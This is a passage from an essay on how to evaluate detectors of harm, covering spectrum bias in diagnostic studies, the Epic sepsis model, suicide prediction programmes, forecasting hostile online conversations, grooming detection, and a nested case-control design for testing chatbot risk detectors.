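| Researchers collected the data retrospectively | – | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Different methods of confirming the diagnosis | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Incomplete blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |

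The 4.9 figure is the largest in the table and the least certain, because it comes from five studies of two tests. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Rutjes and colleagues also used a statistical model that lets the inflation differ from test to test. Lijmer and colleagues had assumed it was the same for all tests, which gave them narrower intervals even though they had fewer than half as many studies.

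Studies that compared patients with other kinds of controls showed almost no inflation, presumably because many of those controls were harder to distinguish from the patients. But the interval extends to 3.4, so this result is consistent with the earlier estimate of 3.0.

Choosing patients whom a doctor had referred for the test halved the odds ratio. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that obviously ill patients go straight to treatment and obviously well patients never get the test, which leaves the doubtful cases. A conversation-level detector could score worse for the same reason if a developer tested it only on chats that an older filter had sent to human reviewers.

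A larger analysis of 705 studies found no significant average effect from comparing known patients with controls, and its results varied widely between tests. Threefold is therefore a reasonable first guess at the inflation, but dividing a particular detector's score by three would not correct it. Drawing both groups from the same pool of suspected cases is safer, and *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* found that this gives valid estimates of accuracy.

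The small measured effects of blinding may also be misleading. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that the odds ratio may barely move when a bias causes offsetting changes in sensitivity and the false-positive rate. For example, a radiologist who expects cancer may recall more women who have it and more who don't.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested the detector in a mental-health chatbot called Sona on a public set of dialogues. The detector flagged all 58 dialogues in which clinical experts had found ongoing, active suicidal thoughts, and only two of 309 "strict-negative" dialogues. The strict negatives contained no crisis and no other signal that would justify an alert, so the comparison left out the ambiguous dialogues.

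The detector then ran for 30 days on the chats of 650 people and raised 50 alerts. Clinicians completed 21 assessments after such alerts, and no one reported current suicidal thoughts in any of them. Some of the alerts were probably right, since a person can mention suicidal thoughts in a chat and no longer have them when a clinician calls. Clinicians also did not reach more than half of the people with an alert of any kind. Even so, the near-perfect score on the dialogues gave little indication of what the clinicians would find.

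### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

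One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had relied on billing codes, which can show that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay but are a poor guide to when it began. The timing matters because an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough.

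Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model did no better in two county emergency departments and concluded that it did not achieve meaningful sensitivity.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether a sepsis prediction model gave doctors information they did not already have. They used the records of about 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.62 when they included every score from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47 when they excluded the scores that came after doctors had already recognised the illness.

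The method may partly explain why the result was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. If each patient counts by their highest score, a patient whose doctor suspects sepsis after two hours has only those two hours to reach a high score, while one who stays for a week without sepsis has many more chances. The model probably had little or no ability to warn doctors of sepsis they didn't already suspect.

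### How a record can contain the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order goes into the patient's record. The model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would count this as a correct prediction.

Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. Even a model that mostly repeats what doctors suspect could benefit patients if its alarm makes doctors act faster.

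Chat logs also contain signs that others suspected danger. A chatbot may respond to signs of danger by giving the number of a crisis line, refusing a request or writing in short, careful sentences. A user may mention that her sister has hidden her pills. The company may have added a safety note or a warning to the account. A detector given all of this can score well by detecting that someone else has already noticed the danger.

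OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help. A detector could flag his chats from those replies alone, without using anything he wrote. It would then fail on the conversations where it is needed most, those in which the chatbot didn't detect the risk. Developers can check for this by rerunning the detector with the chatbot's replies removed, or by counting only flags raised before the first referral to a crisis line.

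A late alarm can be more useful with a chatbot than in a hospital. A doctor who orders a blood culture is already responding to the sepsis, so a later alarm adds little. When a chatbot gives out a phone number, there may be nobody able to help who knows about the danger, and a later flag could still bring in a person. The cut-off point should therefore be the moment when someone able to help found out if the aim is to measure practical benefit, and the chatbot's first sign of concern if the aim is to measure how well the detector identifies danger from users' messages.

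### The second version, and how to count its alarms

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, for which it had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time, testing in practice supported the company's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only scores from before doctors ordered cultures, antibiotics or a related blood test lowered the AUC by no more than 0.03 in any of the four systems, so the new model must rely much less than the old one on what doctors have already done.

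Most of the model's alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. On Epic's advice, the evaluation excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

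The definition of sepsis also depends on doctors' decisions, because a patient counts as a case only after receiving cultures and antibiotics. Patients with untreated sepsis are counted as not having it. An alarm could even be counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small.

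It is also unclear how early an alarm has to be. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the formal definition of sepsis. In two of the four health systems, the typical correct alarm came later than the clinicians would have started treatment. But a questionnaire about sepsis prompts its readers to think of sepsis, and busy doctors on a ward are slower. In the four systems, the typical correct alarm came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors actually acted.

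In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the new model's AUC depends heavily on which scores the evaluator counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual method counts each patient once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else.

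Choosing the scores this way requires knowing who got sepsis and when. The method doesn't count a false alarm raised three days before a patient got sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, so they have little time to set off false alarms. On 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, this method gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. Tuttle and colleagues then went through the stays hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

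| Version | Study | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wong, Otles and colleagues | Before sepsis began | 0.63 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues | Before doctors recognised sepsis | 0.47 |
| 1 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
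| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Before doctors recognised sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | One per patient | 0.86 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | Hour by hour | 0.62 |

Part of the drop from 0.86 to 0.62 comes from a harder task rather than a correction of bias, since it is harder to predict sepsis within eight hours than sepsis at some point. The drop was also smaller in the four health systems, where the scores had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours. Unlike the Boston hospitals, those hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients.

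A detector that rescores a user's chats after every message raises the same problem. Suppose it sounds 40 alarms about one user between January and May, and the user dies in the last week of May. An evaluator who takes the highest score from that week records one success and leaves out the 39 earlier alarms that staff had to deal with and that nothing followed.

### Predicting suicide from health records

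*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models that estimate a patient's risk of suicide from diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier visits. The models came from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but for deaths by suicide, most had a precision of 1% or less.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports an AUC of 0.86 for a model that predicts death by suicide after a mental-health visit. The 5% of visits the model rated riskiest accounted for 48% of the deaths. Yet only 0.26% of the patients in that group, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days. That was roughly ten times the average patient's risk of about one in 3,700.

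Belsher and colleagues' review of suicide prediction models included only cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, so the models did not have the advantage of easy test cases. The review judged the studies' quality to be generally high. The models' precision is low because suicide is rare, and a better choice of test cases would not raise it.

But precision depends heavily on the outcome chosen. In the same high-risk group, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days, about 20 times as many as died. A developer who reports a detector's precision should therefore say whether it refers to deaths, attempts or alarming messages.

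According to *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, critics object that acting on such flags would mean "excessive intrusion or coercion" for many people who were never going to take their own lives. They also worry that a low score gives false reassurance. In the example above, 52% of the deaths followed visits outside the high-risk group.

### When a flag that is usually wrong is still worth acting on

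Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that whether a tool's precision is too low depends on what the flag is for. Low precision may not be a problem if the flag does the patient no harm and the response to it has other benefits.

A 2021 economic analysis by Ross and colleagues estimated how precise a model would have to be to justify its cost in American primary care. A precision of 0.07% for deaths was enough if flagged patients received a phone call and a safety plan (a list of steps the patient can take in a crisis). A course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required 0.2%. The model with a precision of 0.26% would meet both thresholds, although its figures come from mental-health visits. Even the invented detector in the opening section, which was right about once in 1,100 flags (about 0.09%), would just meet the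 first.

This is a good argument against dismissing a detector for low precision alone. But it assumes that the response to an alarm works, and there is little evidence on whether it does. As of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no sufficiently rigorous study of the effect of using a suicide risk model.

The largest programme to try the idea is REACH VET, run by the health service for American military veterans. Each month a model identifies the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide, about 6,800 people a month in 2021 (*Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*). Staff then contact them and review their care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that the programme was associated with 5% fewer patients having a documented suicide attempt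 over six months, and with more patients receiving a new safety plan.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, compared deaths among flagged patients with deaths among those just below the threshold, before and after the programme began. Over 24 months, the programme was associated with 8% fewer suicides, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 24% more. Over 12 months, it was associated with more suicides, but this result was not significant either.

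The programme may well prevent some deaths that a study of this size can't detect. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, nearly six times as many observations as they had. Across the two risk groups, about one observation in 470 was followed by suicide within six months, which is well above the economic analysis's threshold for a phone call. So a flag can be precise enough by that threshold to justify a cheap response, even if researchers still can't tell after several years whether the response saves lives.

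A randomised trial has tested an earlier step, whether an alert gets doctors to ask about suicide. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) studied 596 appointments at neurology clinics where a model estimated the patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more. In half of them, a warning popped up on the doctor's screen, and in the rest a note appeared only in a side panel. Doctors decided to assess the risk in 42% of the appointments with a pop-up and 4% of those without.

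No suicide attempt was on record for any of these patients in the following 30 days, so the trial can't show whether asking helped. The model's average predicted risk for the 561 patients was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts. The pop-ups can't explain the difference, because about ten of those attempts should have come from the group whose doctors rarely asked. Unless many attempts never reached the medical centre's records, the model's probabilities were far too high for these clinics. Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that researchers who predict suicide almost never check calibration, which is whether a predicted risk of 3% comes true about 3% of the time. Anyone using a predicted risk to decide whether a response is justified needs that check first.

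The response to an alert must also be as harmless as its supporters assume. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people whom Sona's alerts had flagged. Those whom a clinician had contacted generally appreciated it, but several were surprised that a person had called, even though the app had told them this might happen. One felt uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger on the phone.

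A simple first response, such as a text message, can also lead to a more drastic one. One Sona user texted a clinician about having suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician called the county crisis service, which coordinated with the police. Officers visited the user, who denied intending suicide. The clinician had good reason to call, but *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* lists police "wellness" checks among the responses that can do harm. A developer who considers only the burden of the first text message will underestimate the harm a false alarm can do.

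## Forecasting which online conversations turn hostile, with paired controls

Since 2018, researchers who forecast hostility in online discussions have paired each discussion that turned nasty with a similar one that didn't. This makes forecasting harder, just as medical tests tend to do worse when the healthy people in a study resemble the sick ones. These researchers also have an advantage over anyone studying chatbot incidents, because the bad outcome, a personal attack, happens in the conversation itself. They don't have to follow the participants for months to learn how it ended.

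### Pairs from the same talk page

Wikipedia's editors discuss each article on a public "talk page". In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) looked for discussions there that began politely and ended with one editor insulting another. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so they used an automatic toxicity score to find candidates. They kept the 14% of candidates in which three crowdworkers all saw a personal attack in the last comment. Other workers checked that nothing before it was rude.

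They then paired each of these discussions with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible, and discarded any without a match, which left 635 pairs. Subjects such as politics and religion attract more attacks, so without the pairing a model could have scored well just by recognising the subject.

The model received only the first comment and the first reply, because a warning is most useful while hostility can still be prevented. Every conversation has a first exchange, so the cut-off is the same for both conversations in a pair, and the model cannot use their length or later tone to identify the one that turned hostile.

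One pair comes from the page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which a group of Soviet hikers died mysteriously. In one discussion, an editor asks "Why there's no mention of it here?" and gets another question in reply. In the other, an editor asks whether a newspaper is a reliable source and offers to look for more. Across all the pairs, openings that led to an attack had more direct questions and sentences starting with "you", and fewer thanks, greetings and hedges such as "it seems".

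The task was to pick which of two discussions would end in an attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model based on politeness and types of opening was right 61.6% of the time, or 64.9% with toxicity scores added. Human volunteers saw the two openings side by side and knew that one discussion had ended in an attack, but not which one, so hindsight could not improve their accuracy. Even with this information, the majority vote of three volunteers was right on only 72% of 100 pairs (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%).

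Judging one conversation alone is harder than choosing between two. If readers' suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for conversations that turn hostile and those that don't, 72% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 66% on single conversations.

The controls were still more civil than ordinary talk page conversations. Zhang and colleagues accepted a conversation as civil only if every comment had a low toxicity score. This excluded many heated arguments that never led to an attack, which are the conversations most likely to cause false alarms.

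### A forecast after every comment

A moderator watching a live discussion doesn't know when it will end or whether an attack is coming. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) built a model called CRAFT that updates its forecast after every comment. It first learns how discussions usually develop by predicting replies in a million unlabelled conversations, then trains on labelled ones. Without the first step, the model did no better than guessing.

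CRAFT raises an alarm the first time its estimated probability of an attack passes a threshold. The alarm counts as correct only if it comes before the attack. On an enlarged Wikipedia set of 4,188 conversations, CRAFT had an accuracy of 66.5%, a sensitivity of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 44.1%. The 2018 method, which used only the first exchange, had an accuracy of about 59% when it judged these conversations one at a time. This figure is inferred from its reported precision and false-positive rate.

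CRAFT's average lead time, counted from its first alarm to the attack, was three comments. More than half of the correct alarms came at least three hours before the attack, and 39% came at least 12 hours before. Since CRAFT missed 23% of the attacks, it gave at least 12 hours' notice of about 30% of all attacks.

These figures are less impressive than they seem because lead time covers only correct alarms. CRAFT also raised alarms in 44% of civil conversations. If the conversations that ended in attacks had looked exactly like the civil ones, it would still have raised "correct" alarms in 44% of them, compared with the actual 77%. Lead time therefore partly measures how quickly a model raises alarms in any conversation, hostile or not. Comparing these lead times with the timing of alarms in the paired civil conversations would show how large that effect is.

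*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The dataset pairs each conversation that contains an attack (a comment a moderator removed for rudeness or hostility) with a civil one of similar length under the same original post. The table shows four of the models.

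| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 comments |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 comments |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 comments |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments |

CRAFT has the longest lead time and the lowest accuracy. A developer who advertised only lead time and sensitivity would choose it, even though it raises false alarms in more than half of the civil conversations.

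Researchers can also train a model to warn earlier. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) did this in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. The method made forecasts slightly less accurate where the labels were good, but it did badly where they were noisy.

When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma2 only the latest comment instead of the whole conversation, its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. Much of what these models detect may therefore be tension in single comments. Such tension is easier to detect in the ChangeMyView conversations, because nobody checked that the comments before the removed one were civil.

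General-purpose language models can predict hostility too often. According to *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), GPT-4o predicted an attack in 73.6% of a set of Wikipedia conversations, although only half of them contained one and its instructions included balanced examples. Its sensitivity was high because it over-predicted attacks. GPT-4o is an old model now, but *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) notes that most tests of language models on this task have used summaries or full dialogues instead of forecasts after each turn.

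### Conversations that look dangerous and recover

Part of the false-alarm problem comes from training. Researchers usually train these models on each conversation up to just before its last comment, because only the final outcome has a label. A discussion that nearly turned into a fight and then calmed down appears in the training data only in its calm state. Tran and colleagues think this is why the models overestimate the risk in tense moments. Across their six best models, each trained five times, the best threshold was above 50% in 28 of 30 runs and averaged 65%. A chatbot detector trained only on the last stretch of each transcript could have the same fault.

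Tran and colleagues also measured whether models withdraw alarms appropriately. Gemma2 raised an alarm but had withdrawn it by the end in 15.0% of the conversations. Of those conversations, 56% stayed civil, compared with 31% of all those in which it had raised an alarm. Conversations with a withdrawn alarm were therefore more likely to stay civil, but 44% of them still turned hostile.

People seem to be better than models at holding off on an alarm. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and decide after each whether to raise an alarm or see the next. In their second round, the volunteers had a false-positive rate of 15.6%, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same conversations. Accuracy was similar because the volunteers caught only 55.6% of the attacks. They raised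 false alarms in seven of 45 readings of civil conversations, so their true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

The model's risk estimate averaged 61% when the volunteers raised the alarm and 72% when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply demanding stronger evidence. The estimate then fell after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of the volunteers'. Kim and colleagues conclude that people sense when tension is about to pass. That is plausible, but regression to the mean must explain some of the difference, since the model raises an alarm only when its estimate is unusually high.

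To imitate the volunteers, Kim and colleagues had a language model write ten possible next replies whenever the risk passed the threshold. If at least eight of them brought the risk back below the threshold, the system waited for the real reply. In one argument about Leonardo DiCaprio's girlfriends, a user asked a pointed question that looked like the start of a fight. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The user later explained that the question was sincere, and the conversation stayed civil.

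Waiting cut the false-positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy unchanged at 70.9%, but sensitivity fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Most of this is the ordinary trade-off between false positives and sensitivity. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate reached 26.7% gave a sensitivity of 66.8%, so the simulated replies added about 1.6 points of sensitivity. The comparison slightly favours the raised threshold, because Kim and colleagues picked it using the test answers.

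The benefit was smaller on the Wikipedia set, where raising the threshold worked better than waiting. Kim and colleagues point out that this set contains few recoveries, because the original filtering removed conversations that had rude comments before the end. This limits how much a method designed to recognise recoveries can improve the forecasts. False alarms also matter to users. In an earlier study of a tool that warns people about tension in their discussions, 62% reported false alarms as a common problem.

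### Attacks that came without warning

Researchers can make forecasting look easier by removing attacks that nobody could have foreseen. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied discussions on GitHub, where programmers share code. They took controls from the 15 threads before and the 15 after each toxic thread in the same project. They also checked the controls and found that 23 of the 230 they read were toxic too.

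Their best system had a precision of 94.5% and a sensitivity of 86.2%, far better than the results on Wikipedia and Reddit. But they had removed 34 of 198 toxic threads because the hostility came without any earlier sign. If the system had missed all 34, its sensitivity would have been 71%. Excluding these threads suits a study of how arguments escalate, but a moderator has to deal with them too.

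The cut-off may also have made the system's task easier. The system saw each toxic thread up to the first toxic comment, but Imran and colleagues describe no matching cut for the other threads. If those ran to the end, some would have ended with a solved problem and a thank-you, making them easy to recognise as harmless. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil avoided this by hiding the last comment of every conversation, civil or not.

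Imran and colleagues also studied their toxic threads for warning signs, used what they found to write the system's instructions, and tested the system on the same threads. They then tried it on 308 threads from another research team, 21% of them toxic. Precision fell to 75.3%, while sensitivity held up at 84.6%. Precision fell partly because toxic threads were rarer in the second set, but the false-positive rate also rose, from about 4% to 7%.

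### Child grooming, with decoys and strangers

Other fields have used controls that are much easier to tell apart from the harmful cases. For years, most research on detecting adults who groom children online has relied on PAN 2012, a data set made for a competition. Its grooming chats come from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose volunteers posed as children to help the authorities convict offenders. Its harmless chats come from public chat channels and Omegle, a site that connected strangers.

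Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, point out that the grooming chats all involve volunteer decoys instead of real victims, while the harmless chats involve no decoys. A detector could therefore score well by recognising how the decoys write. The dataset's organisers made the task harder by including sexual chats between consenting adults. The dataset isn't balanced, since only 2.58% of the chat segments are grooming. The organisers also cut the chats into short segments without keeping their order, so it is impossible to tell how early in a chat a detector would flag grooming.

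Vogt and colleagues built a better set from 497 complete grooming chats, averaging 2,075 messages, and the harmless PAN 2012 segments. Their detector reads a sliding window of 50 messages and raises an alarm when more than five of the last ten windows look like grooming. Since no single message marks the moment of harm, they count forward from the start of the chat instead of back from an attack. An alarm after *l* messages gets a penalty of

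penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−k·(l − 1)))

which is 0 for an alarm at the first message and approaches 1 as the alarm comes later. The constant k sets how fast it rises. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats that the detector catches. Multiplying speed by the F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity that is low if either is low, gives one figure for accuracy and earliness together.

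The best detector had an F1 of 0.89 and a speed of 0.91, for a combined score of 0.81. Speed was measured on whole chats but F1 on segments, because the dataset has no complete harmless chats. The reported precision and sensitivity imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless segments. A harmless chat as long as the average grooming chat would fill about 32 segments, and if errors were independent, 56% of such chats would trigger at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but nobody can measure the actual rate without complete harmless chats. Vogt and colleagues say their models aren't ready for real use, where an alarm might bring in the police.

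A classifier could also use length to tell the segments apart, since grooming segments average 64 messages and harmless ones 36. Childhood's *Natural Language Processing*, a list of research on child protection, mentions a later study that reached an F1 of 0.98 on segments from this set, but better scores on the same data don't remove these problems.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) argues that a label on a whole chat doesn't show which messages were dangerous, so it uses labels on individual turns. Turn labels could help a detector catch grooming earlier, but a labeller who knows that the chat ended in a conviction may see grooming in a friendly question about school.

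### Social media users and real patients

Mental-health researchers have had trouble identifying the harmful cases themselves. Many have trained models to recognise illness from social media posts without knowing who was ill. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) describes how they instead counted people as depressed if they joined a depression forum or posted "I have depression".

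Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained models on three such stand-ins for a diagnosis and then tested them on mental-health patients. The models did well on data like their training data and poorly on the patients. They attribute the poor results to biased samples and to stand-ins that may not measure illness at all. People who announce a diagnosis online are willing to talk about it, and a model may learn to recognise that willingness rather than the illness. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) also cites an excessive focus on scaling up the models. The problem lay in how the researchers chose the harmful cases, so better controls alone would not have helped.

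### What pairing hides

Half the conversations in a paired set turn hostile, so the set doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In the ChangeMyView set, 69% of Gemma2's alarms were correct. If attacks occurred in one conversation in 100 and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge this limitation and expect that a practical system would need a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more attacks.

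Pairing also removes useful information. Suppose attacks occur in 5% of discussions about politics and 0.5% of the rest. Knowing the subject would then help a moderator a great deal, but a detector that used only the subject would score exactly 50% on pairs from the same talk page. An alarm from Gemma2 roughly doubles the odds of an attack, which would raise the risk from 5% to about 10% in politics and from 0.5% to about 1% elsewhere. A political discussion with no alarm could therefore be riskier than a gardening discussion with one.

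Zhang and colleagues had good reason to control for the subject of a conversation, because they wanted to know which ways of speaking lead to attacks. The pairing may also explain why the editors' experience predicted almost nothing in their study (51.2% accuracy), since one talk page probably attracts similar editors. A developer who matches each violent chatbot transcript with a harmless one about violence will learn whether the detector can distinguish a threat from a story, but not how well the subject itself predicts risk.

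## How to test a detector with matched controls and forward follow-up

A developer can learn how often a detector's flags would be wrong in ordinary use by starting with a complete list of accounts and waiting to see which users come to harm. A paired set can't show this. Epidemiologists have a way to do this kind of follow-up without examining every harmless case.

### Controls from a known population

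In a nested case-control study, researchers define a group of people (the cohort) in advance and follow it over time. They examine everyone who had the bad outcome (the cases) and, for each case, one or more controls who had not had it by the date that case did. According to *Which patients to sample in clinical cohort studies*, this can save considerable resources when the outcome is rare. In a variant, the case-cohort study, researchers pick a random sample of the cohort and later add every case outside that sample. This would suit a developer studying suicide, violence and psychosis together, because the same random sample can supply controls for all three.

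The cases and controls must come from the same list. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* contrasts this with studies that pick patients from hospital records. Nobody knows how many people those patients represent, so such a study can't give a test's precision. A test set of notorious transcripts and some harmless chats has the same problem. But a developer who draws 200 accounts at random from a group of 980,000 knows that each one represents 4,900 accounts.

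QUADAS-2, a widely used checklist for studies of medical tests, treats a case-control design as a warning sign, because comparing known patients with healthy volunteers makes a test look more accurate than it is. But *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023) makes an exception for studies that sample both groups at random from a single series of people suspected of having the disease.

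The method is most useful when the disease is rare, the test is expensive or researchers have stored samples, according to *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*. All three conditions can hold for a chatbot. Serious harm is rare, running a large language model over months of everyone's chats costs money, and the company already has the logs.

In 2008 biostatisticians set out a strict version for tests on blood and other biological samples, called PRoBE ("prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation"). Researchers store samples from a whole cohort before anyone knows who will fall ill. Later, a laboratory tests the samples of the cases and of randomly chosen controls without knowing which are which. For a chatbot, the stored sample would be the chat log.

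### Decisions to make in advance

The developer first has to define the outcome precisely enough that two people checking the same records would agree on whether it occurred. "Serious harm" is too vague, but "death by suicide within six months of 31 March, according to the death register" would work. Every account must count as either a case or a control, so the plan also needs a rule for users who die of other causes. These users could form a second control group with its own false-positive rate.

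The developer should also state in advance how good the detector has to be, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The target depends on what a flag leads to. Researchers have suggested a false-positive rate of at most 2% for ovarian cancer screening, and would accept a sensitivity of 20% a year before diagnosis. Another team would accept a false-positive rate of 75% for a test used to decide which women with suspicious breast lesions need a biopsy, as long as it caught 98% of invasive cancers. Doctors were already sending all these women for biopsies, so the test would still spare a quarter of those without cancer the procedure.

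Next, the developer freezes the cohort, for example every adult account active in March. Accounts must stay in the cohort even if the company later bans them or their users delete the app. The developer must also freeze the detector, including its model version, instructions and threshold. Reitsma and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the results inflates accuracy, especially in small studies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, three of which had not fixed the AI's threshold in advance.

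The simplest cut-off point is one date for everyone. If the logs end on 31 March and only deaths from 1 April onwards count, the test can't include a farewell written in May. The developer should then report sensitivity separately for deaths in the first week, the first month and later, because a chatbot detector that works only in the last week is useful only if someone can respond within days. Researchers tried 35 promising markers for ovarian cancer on stored blood samples from a screening trial. The best one, a protein called CA125, had a sensitivity of 86% in samples from the six months before diagnosis, but every marker did worse in earlier samples, according to *Ovarian cancer screening*.

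The developer can run the detector live and write its flags, with the time of each, to a file that nobody who deals with users can open. This is more convincing than running it later, because the detector can't have used anything that happened after the flag. If there is enough compute to run the detector on every account, this also gives an exact count of flags, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the false-positive rate from a sample. Alternatively, as in PRoBE, the developer can store the logs and run the frozen detector afterwards on the cases and a sample of controls. This takes less compute, but users may delete some of their chats in the meantime unless the developer keeps copies.

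### Collecting outcomes and labels

After the six months, the developer has to look equally hard for deaths among flagged and unflagged users. Only seven of the 13 breast-screening studies checked women with negative results against a cancer registry. The other six reported only cancers that screening had found, so they could not count the ones it had missed.

Suppose 50 users die and the detector flagged 30 of them. The company hears about 27 of the flagged deaths, because staff had been in touch with those users, but only nine of the other 20. It would calculate a sensitivity of 27 out of 36, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. Whoever decides whether an overdose was a suicide should not see the flags, because an alarm from a chatbot could influence the decision.

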